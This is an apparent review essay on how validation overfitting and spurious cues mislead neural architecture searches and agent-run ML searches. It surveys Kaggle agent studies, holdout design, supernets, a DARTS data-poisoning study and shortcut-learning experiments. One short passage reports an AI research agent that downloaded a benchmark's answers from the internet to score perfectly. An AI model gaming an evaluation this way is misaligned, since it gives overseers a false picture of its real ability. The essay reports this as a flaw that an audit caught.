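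For two of the four agents, using test scores throughout the search was no better than using them only for the final choice. Validation scores had led these agents to good solutions, but the agents failed to pick the best one at the end, which looks more like selection noise than a misdirected search. Submitting the three solutions with the best validation scores and counting the best result recovered about 10 points. The gain from choosing by test score also overstates the problem, because the highest test score is partly due to luck on the test data. Toledo and colleagues attribute the mismatch to finite sample sizes, which assumes that the validation and test data share a distribution.

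*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team at Meta, tested the explanation. The team suspected that the scores were unreliable. Agents in the earlier experiments had computed and reported their own scores on splits that could change from one solution to the next, so a weak solution could survive because it got a lucky split. Sometimes a bug in an agent's scoring code produced a perfect score.

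The new system randomly split the labelled data once, and every run used the same split. Agents trained on 80%. A separate program scored their solutions on another 10%, the search set, and showed them only the score. The last 10%, the selection set, played no part until the system chose the final solution. On 30 Kaggle tasks, Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared the full system with a version that went back to self-reported scores. The figures are average percentile ranks on the competitions' leaderboards, where higher is better:

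| Search time | Fixed, hidden evaluation | Self-reported scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

Elsewhere, the paper reports the benefit as 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. By either count, the full system kept improving and the version with self-reported scores did not.

This comparison alone can't separate noise from overfitting, because the new procedure fixed the splits, hid the labels and reserved a selection set all at once. Comparing two ways of choosing the final solution helps to separate them. If the search had overfitted its search set, choosing by search-set score should have given much worse test results than choosing by score on the untouched selection set. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising under both rules. Hambardzumyan and colleagues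 conclude that unreliable evaluation, not memorised data, caused the earlier decline, though they expect true overfitting could become a problem with more computation. Choosing by test score would still have added about 4 points.

Hiding labels works only if the agent can't find them elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, the system beat the best published result on 11, but a manual audit found problems with five of these. In one case, the agent had downloaded the answers to a set of finance questions from the internet and used them to get a perfect score.

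### Agent-run searches over architectures and models

Competition agents change everything from data cleaning to the way they combine models. Four other studies are more relevant to the choice of a model's design. One is Xu and colleagues' search for linear-attention designs. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), two language-model agents designed networks that detect collisions in dashcam videos. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) covers searches on three kinds of sequence: molecules written as text, proteins and English. In *Auto Research for Materials* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents improved predictions of material properties. The models in that study were ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks, but the search worked in the same way.

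| Study | Experiments | Data that guided the search | Holdout | Holdout from the same distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1,773 | Training loss and ten language benchmarks | Six other benchmarks | No, different tasks |
| Li | 10,469 | 10% of one video collection | Another 10% of the collection | Yes |
| Wijaya | 3,106 | 10% of each dataset | None | Not applicable |
| Ning and colleagues | 701 | Five-fold cross-validation | A reserved part of each dataset | Yes |

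In the search by Xu and colleagues, the five finalists gained less on the new benchmarks than on the original ones, and their order changed. The design with the best average on the original benchmarks came third on the new ones, and one design that had originally beaten the baseline fell slightly below it. The two averages rank five of the ten pairs of designs in the same order and five in the opposite order, so Kendall's τ is 0. With five designs this close together, that could easily be chance. During the search, each small trial model had answered only 500 questions per benchmark, so a high score could easily have been luck. Testing on fresh questions from the original benchmarks would show how much of the gain came from luck and reuse.

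Li's validation set was small, with about 150 of the collection's 1,500 videos, and the test set was about the same size. Splitting by video prevented frames from the same recording from appearing in both sets. The five best designs scored between 0.905 and 0.925 in average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the network ranks collisions above other clips. For comparison, an accuracy of 90% measured on 150 videos has a standard error of 2.4 points, more than the 2-point spread among these designs. Li reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between validation and test scores, so the validation ranking was informative but far from exact.

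A programming error did more obvious damage by making the system load the wrong split and score 8,730 of the experiments on a contaminated test set before anyone noticed. Li's main analysis uses only the 3,003 experiments that ran after the last bug was fixed. The scores remain somewhat uncertain because the paper gives the best average precision as 0.9245 in one place and above 0.98 in another without reconciling the two.

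Li also ran 31 random designs on videos from a second fleet with different vehicles and cameras, and a different pretrained image network worked best as the first stage. This suggests that the best design can depend on where the videos come from. But Li trained these networks on the second fleet's videos, so the experiment doesn't show how the first fleet's best design would have performed there without retraining.

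Wijaya's results are harder to interpret because there was no holdout. Each run tried about 100 changes, kept those that lowered the validation loss and reported the lowest loss. The unmodified baseline had only one attempt, so some of its disadvantage may be luck. Comparisons between agents are fairer because each had a similar number of attempts. On English text, an agent that could change the architecture reached a loss of 1.123 bits per byte, while one that could change only settings such as the learning rate reached 1.147. On molecules, the agent restricted to settings did better, at 0.581 against 0.586.

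Wijaya also moved the agents' designs between the three kinds of sequence and found that performance fell by less than 1% for all 41. This seems to be only weak evidence against overfitting, because the whole improvement on molecules was about 1.7%, so a design could lose half of it and still stay under the 1% threshold. A check on three practical chemistry tasks included only three architectures, too few to establish whether a lower validation loss leads to better predictions.

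Ning and colleagues used the most careful procedure. Their agents worked separately on the input features, the model, the numerical representation of the materials and, for some tasks, the training data. Each search used cross-validation within the training portion of a dataset. After all the searches ended, the researchers froze the code, retrained each winning version and scored it once on the holdout data. For nine of the ten properties, the version that looked best during the search was also best on the holdout data, whereas about 2.3 matches would be expected by chance. Among all pairs of versions that weren't tied, 89.3% kept the same order on the holdout data.

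The holdout revealed exceptions, where gains made during the search did not carry over. On the six tasks that included crystal structure, a new representation improved the average result by 1.4% during the search but made it 3.0% worse on the holdout. The losses were concentrated in the two smallest datasets. The only wrong choice among the ten was also made on one of these datasets. A change in the features lowered the error from 42.85 to 38.79 during the search, but on the holdout the error was 26.11, compared with 25.53 for the baseline. That holdout had only 128 examples, so chance variation in it may have contributed to the reversal.

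### Why a holdout from the same distribution misses a shared cue

Ning and colleagues could tell that the gain was false because it depended on the particular examples used in the search and disappeared on the holdout set. If the gain had depended on a spurious cue present throughout the dataset, the holdout set would have contained the same cue, and the gain would have appeared there too.

Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of a collection of cow and camel pictures. Network A uses only the background, and network B uses only the animal's shape, which lets it identify 90% of animals on any background. A search selects A because it scores 95% and B scores 90%. An engineer then tests both networks on 10,000 new pictures from the same collection, which neither the search nor the training has used. A again scores about 95% and B about 90%, a lead of more than 13 standard errors.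 Testing on a million such pictures would only make the engineer more confident in A. After deployment, where the background no longer predicts the animal, A's accuracy is 50% and B's is still 90%.

Bertran and colleagues made their holdouts mostly by splitting a standard test collection in half at random, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues used random splits too. These holdouts would also fail to reveal such a cue, though they can reveal luck, reuse and training on the validation data, the problems they were meant to catch. The bound doesn't account for such a cue either, since $R$ is the expected loss under $P$.

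Compressing the strategy into a short prompt would not help either. An architecture that favours the background may take no more words to describe than one that favours the shape of the animal. The reproducer would train the background-favouring architecture on pictures with the same cue, get the same high validation score and pass the test. Accidents of a validation set are hard to describe in 32 tokens, but the prompt doesn't need to describe the cue, because the reproducer learns it again from the training data.

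Detecting the cue requires data in which it no longer predicts the label, usually from another environment. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test for agents that choose training data, scores the agents' final models on a different distribution that stays hidden throughout the search.

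## Why a search can prefer a network that relies on a spurious cue

A search will choose a network that relies on a spurious cue, and the choice will be a mistake, if five premises hold:

1. The validation data contain the same cue as the training data.
2. Some candidate architectures rely on the cue more than others after training.
3. Relying on the cue raises the validation score.
4. The search is strong enough to find the candidates that rely on it.
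5. The cue predicts the label less well in deployment.

The first four conditions explain why the search picks the network, and the fifth makes that choice bad. If any of the five doesn't hold, a validation gain can still disappear, but for a different reason, such as luck or supernet misranking.

### An invented example

Suppose, in the cow and camel example, that the background matches the animal in 95% of the collected pictures but only half of the deployment pictures. Both animals are equally common, and the search space contains two kinds of architecture. Here, architecture A learns the animal's shape and is right 85% of the time on both sets, while architecture B learns the background.

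| | Validation accuracy | Deployment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A (shape) | 85% | 85% |
| B | 95% | 50% |

The search picks B, which is 35 points less accurate than A in deployment. More validation data again makes the wrong choice more likely. If errors are independent, the chance that A outscores B by luck is about 1% with 100 validation pictures and below one in a trillion with 1,000.

B's accuracy always equals the share of pictures in which the background matches the animal, so B is the better network wherever that share is above 85%. If the share fell from 95% to 90% in deployment, B's lead would halve, but the search would still have chosen the better network.

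Now suppose the engineers break the cue in a fraction $s$ of the validation pictures by giving them random backgrounds. B's score becomes

$$0.95(1-s) + 0.50s = 0.95 - 0.45s$$

which is below 0.85 when $s$ is more than 0.10/0.45, or about 22%. If the engineers instead gave each of these pictures the other animal's usual background, about 11% would be enough.

The outcome also depends on how many candidates the search tries. Suppose 5% of the architectures resemble B and the rest resemble A. A random search that tries $k$ architectures includes at least one like B with probability $1 - 0.95^k$. If the validation set is large enough to rank the two kinds correctly, the results are as follows:

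| Architectures tried | Chance of including one like B | Average validation accuracy of the choice | Average deployment accuracy of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 85.5% | 83.3% |
| 20 | 64% | 91.4% | 62.5% |
| 200 | 99.996% | 95.0% | 50.0% |

In this example, a more thorough search gets a better score and a worse network.

### Validation data that share the cue

A random split puts the spurious cue in both the training and validation sets. Biderman and Scheirer describe a case in which researchers reported that networks could identify criminals from photographs of faces. The "criminal" pictures were mugshots from government sources, and the others were ordinary photographs from the web. A later analysis found that differences between the two sources completely explained the results. Any random split of such a collection would reward a network for recognising mugshots.

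Average accuracy counts exceptions, such as cows on sand, only in proportion to how common they are. Even if a large collection contains many exceptions, they lower the score of a network that relies on the background only slightly when they are a small share of the pictures. In the invented example, 5% of the validation pictures are exceptions, and B gets every one of them wrong but still scores 10 points higher overall.

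Besides using validation data from another environment, engineers can score the exceptions separately, but this works only if there are enough of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways of correcting networks that rely on a cue. It chose among corrected models by their average accuracy over groups, so rare groups counted as much as common ones. When the rare groups had few validation examples, these scores were much too high. On one task, recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, the setting with the best validation score did not do best on the test data.

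### Differences between candidates

Perhaps every flexible network will learn a spurious cue if the data contains one. The search would then do no extra harm, because a randomly chosen architecture would fail just as badly in deployment.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) gives this objection some support. With ordinary training, networks of every size did poorly on the groups where the cue fails. But when training gave those groups extra weight, larger networks did better than smaller ones on average and worse on those groups. Size, which is part of the architecture, can therefore affect reliance on a cue, but the effect depends on the training method. The argument holds as long as some candidates rely on the cue more than others.

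### Why reliance raises the score

A network that used both the background and the shape would keep some of its accuracy when the background stopped helping, but it may not score higher than B in validation. Suppose that in the invented example each cue gives a yes-or-no answer and their errors are independent. The background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of the pictures, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. The most accurate rule is therefore to follow the background whenever the two disagree, which gives the same answers as B. Shape improves accuracy only if the answers come in degrees, so that a clear shape can outweigh an ambiguous background.

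Experiments on choosing between trained models show a similar preference. In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. They used ordinary training and three methods meant to reduce reliance on the background, trying several settings for each. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among groups defined by both label and background, such as waterbirds on land.

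For each of the three methods, choosing the model with the best average validation accuracy gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing by worst-group validation accuracy. The model chosen by average accuracy did no better on the worst group than a comparable network with ordinary training, so this choice cancelled the method's benefit. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports a similar drop on Waterbirds and on celebrity photographs.

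Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that when training stops also matters. Networks tend to learn the cue first. While they unlearn it, they improve on the exceptions but temporarily lose accuracy on the far more numerous ordinary examples. Average validation accuracy can then fall, so a rule that stops training when the average falls may keep the more biased network. Both studies varied training settings, not architectures, so they support the premise about selection by average score but don't test architecture search itself.

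The preference varies by dataset. *Domain Conditional Predictors for Domain Adaptation* (2021) tested models on a type of image left out of training. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the models that did best on familiar types were well below the best model on the new type. On DomainNet, a larger collection, accuracy on familiar images was a better guide. Part of the gap is due to chance, because the best model on the new type was chosen using its results on that type.

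### Search methods against random choice

Many search methods have struggled to beat random choice, but this would undermine the fourth premise only if "random choice" meant random sampling, which returns a single random architecture without comparing any. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes this from random search, which selects by score. In the invented example, random search almost always picks B after 200 draws, so a method that merely equals it can still favour a network that relies on a spurious cue. A method would avoid this problem only if it did no better than random sampling, and then there would be no reason to use it.

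In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared search methods with random sampling. They ran each method ten times, then trained the chosen architectures and ten random ones from scratch in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the random architectures averaged 96.5% accuracy, while DARTS, ENAS and NAO averaged 96.6% to 96.9% and BayesNAS averaged 96.0%. On a text-prediction task, random architectures beat DARTS and NAO on average. Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods perform much like random choice, although their tests found the small gains of ENAS and NAO on CIFAR-10 statistically significant.

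One explanation is that nearly every architecture in these spaces is good. Yu and colleagues tested this on NASBench-101, a collection of 423,624 architectures with known accuracies. The best design NAO found in ten runs ranked 19,552nd, in the top 4.6%, which gives it a 62% chance (0.954¹⁰) of beating all ten of ten random draws. The chances for the best DARTS and ENAS designs were 24% and 7%. Beating all ten is a demanding standard, since even the best ENAS design beat 77% of the space, but the methods clearly missed much better architectures.

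The supernet largely caused the poor search results. When Yu and colleagues instead scored each candidate by its accuracy after separate training, the chance of beating ten random draws rose to 92% for NAO and 90% for ENAS. The same search strategy can therefore perform well or badly depending on how accurately it scores candidates.

Supernets can also work well. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, introduced TuNAS, a search method with an improved way of training the supernet. They tested it on ImageNet in three search spaces, against random networks of nearly the same speed. The table gives validation accuracy after training from scratch:

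| Maximum size of the search space | One random draw (average) | Best of 20 | Best of 250 | TuNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10²¹ | 74.1% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| About 10²⁸ | 72.1% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| About 10⁴³ | 71.7% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 76.6% |

One TuNAS search took about as much compute as 15 to 30 random draws, but it found a better architecture than the best of 250 draws. Its advantage over random search was largest in the largest space, where good architectures are harder to find by chance. Random search also missed the best architecture in the smaller NASBench-101 space. According to *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), the architecture with the highest validation accuracy among 2,000 random draws averaged 93.66% on the test set, compared with 94.18% for the best architecture available.

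Even a weak search might pick out networks that rely on a strong cue. The random architectures that Yu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 varied by only about 0.2 points, so a noisy ranking could easily miss the best ones. A 10-point advantage from a cue would be much harder to miss. However, a supernet's shared weights might come to use the background in every candidate, which would hide the difference between them.

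### Random choice in recent searches

In recent work, neither simple nor elaborate search methods are consistently better. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a survey, still describes random search as often matching or beating structured methods on a fixed budget. In Jeong and colleagues' system, where a language model designs the search space, random search and regularized evolution each won on three of six tasks.

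The search space mattered much more than the search method. On a task made from tiled CIFAR-10 images, random search had an error of 11.28% after 160 trials in the language model's space, but 69.10% after 1,000 trials in an older, more general space. Even random search does well in a space full of high-scoring designs, and those designs could include some that score well because of a spurious cue. In the invented example, raising the share of B-like architectures from 5% to 20% would raise the chance that 20 draws include at least one from 64% to 99%.

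Searches run by language-model agents can change much more than the settings of a fixed model. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) let agents improve twenty published scientific models. It also tested a restricted version in which agents could use only random search and TPE, a statistical method that learns which settings tend to score well. The restricted version, which could not change the architecture or the loss, recovered only a small part of the gains. Ten of the twenty models were already tuned, so further tuning had less room to improve them.

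Li, whose own software ran the dashcam search, reports an average precision of 0.985 after 50 experiments guided by language models and 0.965 after 50 random ones. With only about 150 validation videos, much of that gap could be due to chance. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) compares agent systems on language-modelling problems. A minimal system called Sequential Search came second with both language models tested, ahead of several more complex systems. TPE did much worse than all the agent systems.

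However, agents don't always outperform conventional tuning. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) gave an agent and a conventional tuning method 50 trials each on four datasets. Conventional tuning matched or beat the agent on three of them, though the agent had only one run per dataset. The agent's validation gains were small and did not consistently carry over to the test results. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for many current searches, but it should be checked for each one, preferably against both random sampling and random search.

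### A search on poisoned data

Tampering with the search data is another way to test how strongly they influence the chosen architecture. In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make DARTS choose bad architectures by altering 1%, 5% or 10% of the CIFAR-10 images used in the search. They kept the labels correct and made the changes too small for people to notice. They calculated the changes to shift the operations' shares, α, away from convolutions and towards skip connections and pooling, which summarises nearby pixels and has no learned weights.

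Coalson and colleagues first established how bad the result could be. They ran DARTS in reverse, so that it looked for the highest loss, and obtained architectures that averaged 93.46% after normal training. Ordinary DARTS averaged 97.20% and random architectures 96.88%. In each poisoning experiment, they retrained the chosen architecture on clean data, so any damage had to come from the architecture and not from poisoned weights. The results are averages over five runs:

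| Change to the search data | 1% altered | 5% altered | 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed poison, made with one supernet | 97.03% | 97.26% | 97.12% |
| Designed poison, made with six supernets | 97.07% | 97.07% | 97.18% |
| Random noise in the images | 97.15% | 97.19% | 97.06% |
| Random wrong labels | 97.05% | 96.20% | 96.37% |

The designed poison did no more damage than random noise. Wrong labels did more harm, and at rates of 5% and 10% they made DARTS worse than a random choice of architecture. The worst architecture from these runs had one convolution in its main cell, and its other operations were skip connections. Coalson and colleagues suggest that skip connections may add less error when images and labels contradict each other.

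The robustness to designed poison probably does not extend to spurious cues. The poison had to make the search choose architectures that do worse on the clean examples, which were at least 90% of the data. A spurious cue creates no such conflict, because a network that uses it does better on most validation examples. Following the validation score closely should therefore make a strong search resist this kind of poison but also favor networks that use the cue.

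A weak search may ignore both because its choices depend little on the score. DARTS beat random architectures by only 0.32 points on clean data, so its robustness could partly reflect a weak response to the data. But the reversed search and the wrong labels both led it to worse designs, so its choices depended at least partly on the data. Coalson and colleagues also tested on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where an architecture that relied on a cue in the collection would have kept its advantage.

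No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly repeated the experiment with a spurious cue in place of the poison. Work on wrong labels has continued, however. *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift* (2026) searches for the design of a second network that weights each training example, to deal with wrong labels and unequal class sizes together. This addresses the kind of damage that hurt DARTS most, but an example with a spurious cue usually has a correct label, so a method that looks for wrong labels may not reduce its weight.

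### When the cue weakens

Some cues remain reliable, and avoiding them reduces accuracy. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example in which a model without causal constraints had lower error than a causally constrained one on familiar data, but higher error after a shift. The constrained model would therefore have been the less accurate choice if no shift had occurred.

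The choice therefore depends on how likely the cue is to fail. In the invented example, suppose the background becomes useless in deployment with probability $q$ and otherwise stays 95% reliable. B's expected accuracy is then $0.95 - 0.45q$, so A is the better choice when $q$ is above about 22%. The same threshold applies to the share of validation pictures with a broken cue, because both calculations mix 95% and 50% accuracy in the same way. Engineers can't estimate $q$ from validation data from a single environment, so they need data from other environments or knowledge of why the cue and the label go together.

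That calculation treats all errors as equally serious. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of a collection in which 98% of the cow pictures show grass. A network that labels a picture "cow" whenever it detects grass could find 98% of these cows but miss every cow on a road, which would make it unfit for a self-driving car. When the exceptions are the dangerous cases, a network like A can be the better choice even if the cue almost never fails.

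## How an architecture can favour one cue over another

A search can favour a spurious cue only if some candidates rely on it more than others. Experiments that change the architecture while keeping the data and training fixed show that architectures differ in this reliance, but training choices can matter just as much.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Unlike predictivity, which depends only on the data, availability also depends on the architecture.

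### Depth and nonlinearity

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data with two features, a core feature and a shortcut. Each was a number whose sign indicated the class, correctly 90% of the time for the core feature and 85% for the shortcut. They combined the two features into an input of 100 numbers, in which the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature. They trained networks of different depths on the same 3,200 examples, compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier, and found that deeper networks relied on it more.

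In another comparison, both features were 90% predictive, but the shortcut was 32 times as large as the other feature. Networks whose neurons applied a nonlinear activation function to the weighted sum of their inputs relied on the shortcut more than networks without one.

A theoretical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gives the direction of this bias. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the sizes of the two features in the input, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the distances of their class averages from zero, which grow with predictivity. A linear network has no bias towards the more available feature. A ReLU network has one when

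$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2) > 0$$

A feature that is 85% predictive has $\mu \approx 1.04$, and one that is 90% predictive has $\mu \approx 1.28$. The less predictive feature therefore gets the advantage once it is about 1.24 times as large as the other. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its practical size, and its derivation uses several approximations.

Backgrounds may be such common shortcuts because they fill so much of a picture. An image network that Hermann and colleagues trained on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square relied on the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds whose background suggested the wrong class. Predictivity and availability are not fully independent, though. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026)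 reports that a cue becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label strengthens.

### Texture, shape and position

The receptive field of a neuron is the part of the picture that can affect its output. One 3×3 convolution covers a 3×3 patch, two in a row cover 5×5, and ten cover 21×21. A network that only averages evidence from small patches can detect fur, but not the outline of a whole animal. If fur is the spurious cue and the outline is the core feature, such a network cannot learn the right solution. Once the receptive field covers most of the picture, the network can use either cue.

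Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether networks trained on ImageNet classify images by shape or by texture when the two conflict. Each test image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape, out of all those that match either the shape or the texture. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had a shape bias of 23.2%. A version that replaced convolution with attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, had a shape bias of 20.2%. Each attention layer covered a 7×7 neighbourhood, but this wider area did not make the network rely more on shape.

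Data augmentation had a much larger effect. Distorting colours, adding blur and noise, cropping less aggressively and training for longer raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%. These changes lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%, so a search that also chose training settings by validation accuracy would have rejected them. But among 16 accurate networks trained with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias, so selecting an architecture by validation score doesn't always favour the more superficial cue.

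Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question whether pictures with conflicting shape and texture measure reliance on texture, because the texture also covers the background and so is unusually prominent. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. They conclude that the network relies mainly on these local shapes.

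With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% after shuffling. Some other designs still depended heavily on local shape, since EfficientNet kept 24% and MobileNetV3 22%. But most of the networks were pretrained with different recipes, so these results don't isolate the effect of architecture. The data also matter, as ResNet-50 networks with the same standard training relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images.

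A cue can also consist of a position. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a 4×4 white square to the images in four collections, at a location that depended on the class. They trained three kinds of network:

- convolutional networks
- fully connected networks, which have a separate weight for every pixel
- vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use attention to combine them

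All three were almost perfect on test images with the squares. Without the squares, accuracy fell most for vision transformers and least for convolutional networks. A likely reason is that a convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so it responds the same way to a white square wherever it appears. A vision transformer normally receives a code for each patch's position, which makes the square's location easy to use. Differences in the networks' capacity could also contribute.

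### Pooling in graph networks

A graph network works on points and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer updates a point by pooling information from its neighbours, usually by taking the sum, the mean or the maximum. These operations keep different information:

| Neighbours' values | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
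| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |

The sum distinguishes all three neighbourhoods. The mean gives the first two the same value because it depends on proportions, not counts. The maximum shows only that at least one neighbour has the value 1.

Suppose the toxic molecules in a collection happen to be larger than the harmless ones. A network that sums values over the whole molecule can easily use size as a cue, while averaging them makes size harder to recover. But if toxicity depends on how many copies of a chemical group a molecule contains, averaging can hide this core feature. The best pooling operation therefore depends on which relation will hold in deployment.

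### Activation functions

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) studied networks with random, untrained weights. Almost all of those with ReLU activations computed simple functions, whose output changes smoothly with the input. With other activations, such as sine waves, larger weights made the functions more complex. Adding neurons to each layer did not affect their complexity, but skip connections made the functions much simpler. The skip connections that DARTS tends to choose might therefore also make simple cues easier to learn, though the researchers did not test this.

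The study tested whether the activation function affects which cue a network learns. Each picture showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and the training target rose with both the digit and the intensity of the colour. The researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant. With a small constant, which favours simple functions, the networks learned the colour more easily. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate constant and fell at larger ones.

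Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, went further and searched for the activation function itself. They represented the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An outer loop adjusted the heights of the points to lower the validation loss, while an inner loop trained the network's weights with the function held fixed. Architecture search has the same two-level structure.

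Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 picture, and either one was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network relied only on the digit. When the digit was random and only the picture predicted the label, the network's accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance. The researchers then searched for activation functions using two different validation sets, one in which only the digit predicted the label and one in which only the picture did. The resulting activation functions led the same kind of network to favour different cues, even though the training images still contained both.

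The outer loop started each round with new random weights, so the preference must have come from the activation function and not from weights left over from the search. The search also produced a different architecture when the validation data contained a different cue.

Even with the function chosen for pictures, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit after enough training. Its accuracy on pictures also stayed below that of a network trained on data where only the picture was informative. The networks were small and fully connected, so the function's effect may differ in larger ones.

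### Memorising backgrounds

A network with more capacity can memorise more individual backgrounds. Hidayat (2026) tested this in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, using images of a black handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 picture. No two digit classes shared a background, so a network could learn the label by memorising which backgrounds belonged to which digit. It had to memorise 10 pictures when each class had one background, and 640 when each class had 64.

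After training, Hidayat reassigned the sets of backgrounds to different digits and tested the networks again. The backgrounds were still familiar but now pointed to the wrong answer. The table compares a small convolutional network, LeNet, with two larger ones called Wide ResNets:

| Network | Weights | Accuracy after shuffling, 8 backgrounds per class | Backgrounds per class needed for over 50% | Backgrounds per class needed for over 90% |
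|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 62,000 | 71.3% | 8 | 32 |
| WRN-16-1 | 175,000 | 13.0% | 16 | 64 |
| WRN-28-1 | 369,000 | 26.6% | 16 | 32 |

Hidayat also measured the background-follow rate, the share of shuffled images for which the network predicts the digit that the background used to indicate. This measures reliance on the background more directly than accuracy does, because a network can make mistakes for other reasons. LeNet's rate was close to 100% with few backgrounds per class and 26.9% with eight. If every digit received another digit's backgrounds, following the background accounts for nearly all of the 28.7% of images that LeNet got wrong with eight. The thesis gives no background-follow rate for the larger networks, so their low accuracy is only indirect evidence that they relied on the background.

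The thesis was mainly about whether averaging the predictions of several networks helps. With eight backgrounds per class, averaging eight LeNets raised accuracy after shuffling to 88.4% and lowered the background-follow rate to 16.3%. With four backgrounds per class, accuracy rose only from 37.5% to 42.1%. The individual networks may not have relied any less on the background, since averaging could also have cancelled some of their errors.

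The results fit Hidayat's explanation that larger networks can memorise more backgrounds before they have to learn the digits. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the largest network did better than the mid-sized one. The networks also differ in depth and use of skip connections, so the experiment shows that architecture has an effect but not which part of the design caused it.

The choice of loss function also had a large effect. The table's results come from training with squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, LeNet's accuracy at eight backgrounds per class was 33.1 points lower, or about 38%. At 64 backgrounds per class, its accuracy was 2.7 points higher with cross-entropy.

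Some runs of the larger networks failed to learn the original task, and Hidayat excluded results with less than 90% accuracy on unshuffled test images. At eight backgrounds per class, this filter removed none of the middle network's 20 results and one of the largest network's 10. Even if the excluded result had been 100% after shuffling, the largest network's average would have risen only to about 34%. The filter had a larger effect at 64 backgrounds per class, where it removed half of the middle network's results. All the networks used the same high learning rate, which may have suited the small network better.

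### The theory of alignment

These experiments suggest that a network most easily learns relations that resemble its own structure. Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners*, try to make this precise. They divide a network into $n$ modules, $\mathcal{N}_1, \dots, \mathcal{N}_n$, and the relation it must learn, $f$, into matching steps, $f_1, \dots, f_n$. The alignment value is

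$$\text{Alignment} = n \cdot \max_i \mathcal{M}(f_i, \mathcal{N}_i, \epsilon, \delta)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the number of training examples that a module needs to learn its step with error at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Despite the name, a lower alignment value means better alignment. Suppose a network has three modules, and the hardest step needs 2,000 examples for the core relation and 300 for the spurious one. The alignment values are then 3 × 2,000 = 6,000 and 3 × 300 = 900, so 5,000 training examples are enough to learn the spurious relation but not the core one.

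Their main theorem compares these values with the size of the training set. After the shift, the network's error is small if there are enough examples for the core relation and large if there are enough for the spurious one. The theorem assumes that both relations fit the training labels perfectly, that only the core relation holds after the shift, and that the features seen in deployment also occur in training.

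The proof relies on a stronger assumption, which Li and colleagues call impractical, that the modules are trained one at a time using the correct intermediate answers. Someone would therefore have to choose a relation before training began. The theorem shows that a well-aligned relation can be learned from relatively few examples, but not that ordinary training, which uses only the final labels, will learn that relation rather than another that fits equally well.

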